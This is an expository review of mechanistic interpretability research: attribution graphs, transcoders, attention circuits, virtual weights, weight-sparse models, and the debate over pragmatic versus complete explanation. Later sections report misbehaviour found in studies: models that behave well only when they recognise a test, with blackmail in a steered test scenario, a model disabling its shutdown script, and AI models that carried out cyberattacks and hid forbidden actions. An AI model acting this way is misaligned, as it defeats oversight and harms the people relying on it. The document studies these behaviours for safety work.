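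Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edited single facts in Gemma 2 2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, then built graphs of the edited model with a transcoder trained on the original. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while the completeness score fell by only 0.06. Neither score changed much on related facts that they had not edited. A researcher who looked only at completeness could easily miss that the transcoder no longer described the part of the model that had changed.

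Friedman and Song also intervened on the unedited model, where changing single latents rarely moved the answer but changing groups did. Activating latents that had appeared after the edit raised the new answer's logit by about 10, compared with 5.9 for the same number of latents chosen by influence in the graph. Choosing by influence worked about as well or better for suppressing the old answer. The researchers reported each group at its most effective strength and layer range, so the absolute sizes of these effects have the same upward bias.

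### Which prompts the researchers chose

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and the researchers call them "existence proofs" and a biased sample. The Dallas experiment is therefore good evidence that Claude can use an intermediate state to find a capital, but little evidence of how often a graph would explain an arbitrary answer. The estimate of a quarter is also rough, because it depends on what the researchers found satisfying and which prompts they chose.

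A graph for one prompt may also miss what several prompts have in common. When Claude gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 latents in the shared groups were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in graphs that trace concepts such as toxicity. Across 100 prompts, the graphs differed at the edges, but the latents that best predicted a concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random ones.

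In a broader search, Patel and colleagues built graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and reviewed ten by hand. Two seemed interesting. In one, the text "the highway begins to follow the North" activated latents for rivers before any mention of water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". This looks like planning, but that hypothesis still needs to be tested with an intervention. The search doesn't measure how often the method works, because nobody checked the other 990 graphs by hand. Their result on questions about capitals, 97 out of 100, is a more useful success rate because they counted every question, though it covers only one simple task.

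## What attribution graphs leave out

The simplifications that make attribution graphs possible can also hide the most interesting part of a computation, as several examples in *Circuit Tracing* show.

### Why a head attends where it does

Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that Claude copied the name from earlier in the text, with direct edges from latents for "Sally" at the earlier token to "say Sally" latents and to the output. It doesn't show why the attention heads attended to "Sally" rather than to another earlier word. On this prompt, the attribution graph explains less than the older work on two-layer models, which had already explained this step with the induction circuit, in which a head attends to the token that followed the previous "Aunt".

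The missing step belongs to the heads' QK circuits, which the graph leaves out because the method freezes the attention patterns.

Induction is familiar enough that a researcher could guess the missing step. Guessing is harder when Claude is asked which year the Second World War ended and given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question and to a latent that fires after it, but doesn't show how Claude chose 1945. Researchers later found three latents that fire on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that they play a crucial role, but the graph leaves out this part of the computation.

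### Explaining attention with pairs of latents

Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to cover this step. A head's attention score depends on the vector at the position that is attending (the query side) and the vector at the position it may attend to (the key side). If an SAE describes both vectors as sums of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = sum over i and j of f_i · g_j · (d_iᵀ · W_QK · d_j) + terms for biases and errors

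Here f_i and g_j are the activations of the query-side and key-side latents, and d_i and d_j are their decoder directions. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the number in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. With 200 active latents at each position there are 40,000 pairs, so the researchers rank them by size and read the largest.

Researchers also need to know which heads to examine. An edge between distant layers can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. With ten heads per layer and five layers in between, there are 11⁵, or about 161,000, ways to pass through at most one head per layer. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that each edge passes through at most one head at a time. But the graph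 no longer uses transcoders, so the MLP layers' non-linearities come back, and an edge through an MLP layer may hold only for that exact prompt.

For "Aunt Sally", the method recovered both halves of an induction circuit. At "Sally", latents for first names on the query side match latents for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side, and the heads copy the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. This matching is looser than in the circuit in two-layer models, which matches identical tokens, and it fits the 2025 description of induction in terms of features.

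To test this account, the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents at "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of the relevant heads. Claude stopped copying "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts instead. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

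The method showed that when Claude is asked a yes-or-no question such as whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they clash. The researchers had not expected this, and they found no clear evidence that Claude first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question. Replacing a "yellow" latent with a "red" one on the query side flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, again without clear signs that Claude had calculated the sum first.

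The multiple-choice explanation is less complete. The heads attend to positions with "correct answer" latents, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Error nodes obscure the inputs those latents receive from other tokens, so it remains unclear how they distinguish 1945 as the correct answer.

The method also explains scores, but a head's attention depends on how those scores compare across positions. If "Sally" gets a score of 4, it receives nearly all the attention when every other token scores 0, but only half when another token also scores 4. The researchers can inspect the competing scores by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also left out the effect of word order, which would matter if a text mentioned two aunts.

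### Wrong answers under a stated harmful purpose

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study a safety-related behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and presented the results as preliminary. They wrote 129 two-choice questions. Claude answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a preceding statement suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. Guessing would give about the same accuracy, so Claude was not reliably choosing the wrong answer.

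In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" latents remained more active on the correct option. The change was in the attention heads that normally select this option. A latent associated with refusing a request and offering an alternative was active on the query side. Together with latents for harmful content on the key side, it lowered the attention scores.

A made-up example shows how this could lead to guessing. Suppose a head normally scores the correct option 2 and the wrong option 0, which puts 88% of its attention on the correct one. Now suppose the refusal latent subtracts 3 from the correct option's score, where the harm latent is strong, and 1 from the wrong option's, where it is weak. Both scores become −1, so the head splits its attention evenly.

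Suppressing the refusal latent restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked just as well, which is good evidence that the latent lowers accuracy through attention.

The account of the harm latents is weaker. In the made-up example, removing the harm latent from the correct option would also solve the problem, because the scores would be 2 and −1. In Claude, removing it did not work consistently, although strengthening the harm latent on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The assessment of harm may be spread over several latents and layers. The researchers also found that the refusal latent interacts with parts of the activations that their dictionary had not captured.

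### Other ways to make attention readable

Kamath and colleagues' method leaves the model's heads as they are, so an explanation may still involve dozens of heads and many pairs of latents. Other researchers look for simpler units with QK transcoders. These are pairs of sparse networks, one for queries and one for keys, that learn to reproduce a head's attention pattern. Because they are trained on the pattern, they don't have to match differences in attention scores that barely affect it. If one token scores 4, for example, it makes practically no difference whether another scores −5 or −10, because softmax turns both into almost zero.

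*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) compares how an attention head's queries and keys vary together when a feature is present and when it is absent. This comparison isolates the directions the head uses to match that feature.

A team at Fudan University replaces both the attention layers and the MLP layers with interpretable substitutes. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can make attribution graphs with a separate type of node for attention for Qwen3-1.7B. A substitute for attention can also introduce errors, and Kamath and colleagues avoided two such designs because error nodes came to dominate the graphs.

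*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further so that its attention heads connect fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the attribution in the retrained model took 16.1 times fewer connections between positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. The explanations are simpler, but they describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

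### A prompt made almost entirely of error nodes

The transcoder itself can fail, as it did on a request with scrambled spelling. The researchers asked Claude for a macro that searches for passwords, disguising much of the request in forms such as "TAhT SEaRChEs", and Claude refused. In the graph, latents related to refusal are active just before the reply, but nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, so researchers cannot trace what led to the refusal.

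A prompt with scrambled words differs greatly from ordinary text, so the cross-layer transcoder probably predicts the MLP outputs badly on it. Larger dictionaries reduce errors on typical text, with diminishing returns, but may not help much with unusual prompts. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts. Activation patching doesn't need a dictionary, so a researcher could still use it to find which of the scrambled words matter.

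Labels that are too broad or too narrow introduce another kind of error, which no error node shows.

### Latents that are switched off

A graph normally includes only active latents, but a model's answer can depend on a latent being off. Claude has "can't answer" latents that make it more likely to decline a question. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, latents for a known person suppress the "can't answer" latents, and Claude answers. The graph omits the suppressed latents, so it doesn't show an important reason why Claude answers. This also makes it hard to explain why a model invents an answer when it lacks the information, because researchers would need to find out what turned the "can't answer" latents off.

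Researchers can add an inactive latent to the graph and see which sources keep its pre-activation below the cut-off, but it is difficult to choose one from tens of millions. In one case, they narrowed the choice by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about the invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at latents active on at least one prompt in each pair. Latents that respond only to the unknown name are good candidates for those that a familiar name suppresses in Claude.

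This works well when a researcher already suspects which contrast matters, but attribution graphs are useful partly because they can reveal mechanisms nobody has thought of. The researchers suggest ablating active latents one at a time and recording which inactive ones switch on. That search would miss a latent suppressed by two others if either one alone is enough to keep it inactive.

### A substitute that computes something else

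A transcoder can predict a layer's outputs accurately and still compute them in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. The layer uses two ReLU neurons for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Each output depends only on its own input. When most inputs were zero in any given example, transcoders learned this input-by-input solution almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder added a latent that activated on this repeated example and produced its whole output.

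The sparsity penalty explains why. The correct solution needs three active latents on the repeated example, and a memorised answer needs only one. Here is a simplified version for positive inputs:

- The memorising latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to all three outputs.
- Each ordinary latent subtracts half of the other two inputs from its own before ReLU, so it stays off on the repeated example.

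| Input | Original layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |

The transcoder gives the correct output on the repeated example and whenever only one input is active. But a graph for the repeated example would show all three inputs contributing to each output, which is false for the original layer. The error shows up only when someone changes an input, as in the last row. If such inputs are rare in the training data, the average reconstruction error will barely reflect the problem.

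Olah proposes penalising differences between the two layers' Jacobians, the matrices that describe how sensitive each output is to each input. On the repeated example, the original layer's matrix has non-zero entries only on the diagonal, while the memorising latent adds entries elsewhere. The penalty removed this latent, though it left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah advises against matching the Jacobian perfectly in real models. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features, some of the layer's sensitivities are by-products of superposition, and a simple explanation should leave them out.

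Because a transcoder has to match the model after every layer, it can't depart far from the original computation. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can depart further, since a latent in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later ones. This may be why the CLT graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" did not show the loop in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other.

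*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that common sparsity penalties can encourage a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to skip steps in the model's computation. Suppose a model computes an intermediate result in one layer and uses it to compute a final result in the next. A faithful CLT needs a latent in each layer. If both latents have an activation of 1 and decoder directions of length 1, and the constants in the penalty are 1, the total penalty is 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. If a single early latent with the same activation writes both results, its two decoder directions joined into one vector have length √2, and the penalty is only tanh(1.41) = 0.89. The graph then shows the early latent producing both results directly, although the model computes the final result from the intermediate one.

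The study confirmed this kind of error in a small network that computes a logical function by a known method. In real language models, it found that CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Nobody knows the correct explanation in those cases, so the disagreement doesn't show which graph is wrong, but it is a good reason to build both graphs before claiming that a model takes a particular number of steps.

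### From one prompt to the whole model

Each attribution graph describes a single prompt, and graphs from many prompts are hard to combine because different latents can play the same role. For example, researchers found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no latent was active on all twelve.

The virtual weights between latents are the same on every prompt, so they seem to give a more general description than an attribution graph does, but they leave out effects that pass through attention heads. When researchers listed the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" latent, many led to latents with no clear connection to games.

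The cause is interference, a by-product of superposition. Because latents' directions overlap, two latents that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them. *Circuit Tracing* therefore corrects each weight V using the activations of the source latent (a_s) and the target latent (a_t) across many texts:

corrected weight = V · average(a_s · a_t) / average(a_t)

The factor after V is the source's average activation, weighted by how active the target is. The next table applies the correction to four made-up targets of one source latent.

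| Relation to the source | Virtual weight | Factor | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked, often active together | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Barely linked, often active together | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Large weight by accident, never active together | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always suppressed by the source | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The correction removes the accidental weight, and in the real example it left many more connections that made sense. However, it also removes the last connection, which matters because it stops the target from activating. The correction ranks the barely linked pair above both, mainly because that pair's latents occur in the same texts.

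Virtual weights are easier to interpret when the analysis is restricted to one task. Among latents active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most virtual weights were interpretable. For example, latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into latents for saying a number ending in 5.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference directly in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder for the MLP layer and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, latents and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. They then estimated how much each weight affects the model's output probabilities. For samples of weights, they also measured whether removing each one improves or worsens the predictions.

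To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has on the prediction makes the prediction worse, though the model's other connections usually outweigh it. When the researchers sorted the weights by their effect on the output instead of by size, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place.

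Large virtual weights can be useful or misleading. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, they linked it to sensible tokens and improved the predictions. For a latent that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, they linked it to Arabic script. Sorting by effect moved the Arabic connections lower in the ranking but left other harmful weights mixed in with helpful ones.

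Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, but it left about 99 million weights, 34 times as many as the model has parameters. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% improved the predictions on average, so even removing all interference would leave far too many weights to read.

Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of those weights provide 90% of the total benefit, although this ignores how the effects might change when many weights are removed together. That is still about 8 million weights in a one-layer model. They suspect that a smaller description would need different units, such as groups of tokens that share a language or a part of speech, so that one connection could replace thousands.

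## Whether to aim at a complete explanation

If explaining most of what a one-layer model does takes millions of weights, a complete account of a large model may be very far off. Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for one. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* calls the two approaches ambitious interpretability, which seeks a full understanding of a network from the bottom up, and pragmatic interpretability, which starts from safety tasks with measurable results.

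Ambitious researchers would be finished when they could describe everything a model computes in understandable parts and use that description to predict its behaviour on untried inputs. Pragmatic researchers who wanted to stop a model from recognising tests could finish once it no longer recognised them, even if they could not explain most of its computation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the goal of interpretability as an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 30 to 60 people worked full time on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering, which is more ambitious. But the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards the pragmatic aim.

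### Why DeepMind and Anthropic changed course

Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their DeepMind team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering and had given SAE research a lower priority. The team still recommends SAEs for discovering things nobody expected. It now wants each project to have a long-term goal and a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that measures progress toward that goal. It advises researchers to try simple methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop new ones only when these fail.

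Nanda and colleagues were disappointed by how little progress work toward a complete explanation, including their own, had made. Superposition and self-repair still made models hard to explain, and SAEs' reconstruction error showed no sign of disappearing. An attribution graph explains one next token, but current models reason at length and use tools over many turns, so an agent's mistake may develop over thousands of tokens. Partial understanding had already proved useful. The team doesn't think work toward a complete explanation should stop, but considers it one bet among several.

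*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to fully understand models by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities are detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise.

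Lindsey argues largely from recent events. Claude and other AI models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

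This second reason complicates DeepMind's advice to start with simple methods such as reading the model's reasoning, which works only if the model writes down what matters. That is a good argument for looking inside models, but it doesn't show that researchers need a complete explanation.

### A model that recognised its tests

Nanda and colleagues' main example of the pragmatic approach is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

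Lindsey's team compared Sonnet's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a conversation with a real user. When they subtracted the difference between these activations during new test runs, Sonnet misbehaved about 8% of the time. This is the simplest form of steering taught in courses such as ARENA. SAEs did not beat it, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

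Simpler methods would have revealed only part of this. Judged by its test scores alone, Sonnet looked perfectly aligned. Its written answers could show that it suspected it was being tested, but not what it would have done if it hadn't. More realistic tests might have shown that, but Nanda and colleagues expect such tests to be very hard to write for future models.

The 8% doesn't estimate how often Sonnet misbehaves in ordinary use, because the steering only partly solved the problem and could have caused some of the bad behaviour itself. The choice of vector also mattered, since several vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without making blackmail more likely in a test scenario. A useful control would be to subtract unrelated vectors of the same length and see whether bad behaviour increases as much.

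In another investigation, DeepMind's researchers explained a model's behaviour without examining its internals. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would be shut down when it asked for its next maths problem, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down should take priority. When the researchers clarified in the prompt that shutdown did, it always complied.

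During an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so, so the auditors needed more than its written reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a new tool that helped find these cases. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The researchers train the two copies together to make the reconstruction accurate, so the text plays the role that latents play in an SAE. This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

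### Models built to be understood

Some researchers who still want complete explanations try to train models that are easier to explain. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training update, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

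When most of a transformer's weights are zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the stream is harmless in an ordinary transformer, but here it would make the zero weights nonzero, so training favors solutions in which individual coordinates have a meaning.

The researchers tested their models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they held everything outside the circuit at its average activation and searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so it was necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

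The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's output to predict the matching closing mark. The circuit explains both where the head attends and what it copies, while an ordinary attribution graph would explain only the copying.

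Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After five tokens, the average is 0.2 in a flat list with one opening bracket and 0.4 in a nested list with two, so a cut-off of 0.3 separates them. But after ten tokens, the average in the nested list has fallen to 0.2, so the model should misclassify it as flat.

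The full model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers had used it to predict a mistake on inputs outside the original task.

However, Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Some of the nodes also had other roles in ordinary text, so a complete explanation of one task may still only partly explain the nodes involved. The sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues have not found a way to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

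They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. The early results are promising, but the sparse model is a substitute, like a transcoder, so researchers have to check whether it computes in the same way as the original.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be interpreted individually, which was not true of ordinary models. The ordinary models included Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters.

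### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition tries to find simple parts in the weights of a model that already exists. An SAE splits the vectors a model produces, while parameter decomposition splits the matrices that produce them. Take a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It is the sum of two simpler matrices:

| | First row | Second row | Output for input (1, 1) | Output for input (1, −1) |
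|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece A | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Piece B | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Original matrix | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (4, 4) | (2, −2) |

All four original weights matter for both inputs, but each input needs only one piece. If a large model's weights split up like this, researchers could explain an answer with the few pieces that produced it. The pieces add up to the original weights, so researchers wouldn't need a separate network that imitates the layer.

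Choosing the split is the difficult part. The same matrix is also the sum of a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 3) and a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), but both of those pieces are active on both inputs. Preferring splits with few active pieces favours the split in the table, but as with SAEs, a sparse description doesn't necessarily match the model's own parts.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) proposes a method of this general kind for finding circuits. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* treats finding a readable set of weight components for ordinary models as an open problem, so the approach has yet to be shown to work on large models.

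### Letting agents do the work

If each circuit takes a researcher a day, a thousand circuits would take about four working years. Cammarata thinks AI agents can remove this bottleneck by running large numbers of experiments directly on a network's neurons and circuits. He says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, far more than in the weight-sparse models.

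Gao and colleagues fully traced a few small computations, but most of the evidence from large models concerns what individual neurons do. Even if agents labelled every neuron correctly, researchers would still have to explain how the neurons work together. Agents make a complete explanation more realistic, but they can help with partial explanations too. Nanda and colleagues count investigations by agents among the field's successes.

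### Would a partial explanation miss the danger?

The main argument for completeness is that a dangerous mechanism could be in the part that nobody has explained. Suppose removing a component would raise the loss by 5 on one prompt in a million and have no effect on the others. The average loss would rise by only 0.000005, so an explanation could leave the component out and still look almost perfect. If the component makes the model sabotage its work when the prompt contains a certain phrase, that omission matters more than everything the explanation gets right.

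A partial method can find a hidden goal in a model but can't show that there isn't one. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that ambitious interpretability might provide real guarantees, such as that a model is honestly reporting its beliefs, and asks what pragmatic work could offer instead. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, thinks that proving the absence of deception is too narrow a goal. For example, if a model puts a serious security flaw into important code, people will need to know whether it was confused or acting deliberately, and a partial explanation could be enough to tell.

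Partial methods can also find problems that ordinary tests miss. Shone and Dunlap examined models after "unlearning", training meant to make them forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Examining the models' neurons helped show that most of the unlearning methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, even though the models did worse on questions about the subject.

The argument for completeness is right that partial explanations cannot guarantee a model is safe, but no current method can guarantee this for a large model. Anyone deciding now whether to release a model has only partial methods to choose from. This favours the pragmatic aim for current safety work, as long as nobody treats finding no problems as proof that a model is safe. It is a weaker argument against pursuing completeness in long-term research, because the need for guarantees may grow as models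 become more capable.

### Measuring progress

DeepMind's team spent the first half of 2024 trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active latents. Nanda says he learned little from this about whether SAEs were useful. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew how useful a small improvement in an imperfect one was. The team learned much more by trying SAEs on actual tasks, where simpler methods often did better.

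But practical tasks can also mislead researchers. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging methods by whether they beat simple alternatives favours the methods that perform best, which may not be the ones that produce understanding. It criticises natural language autoencoders on these grounds, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the model that writes the descriptions can make things up.

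A critic in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replies that nearly all progress comes from small improvements. DeepMind's approach leaves room for curiosity, but the team aims to know within about two weeks whether an idea is working, which would rule out many slow projects. Lindsey's team is less strict. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful while looking for one.

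Both sides can accept predictions about new inputs as a test. Nanda and colleagues say that a proxy task can be a prediction that could turn out false, and they suggest hand-made adversarial examples as one way to test understanding. Gao and colleagues' long lists are examples of this kind. Such a test can show that an explanation of one circuit is good, but not how much of the model remains unexplained. Counting explained circuits doesn't show that either, because nobody knows how many circuits the model has or how many of the unexplained ones matter for safety.
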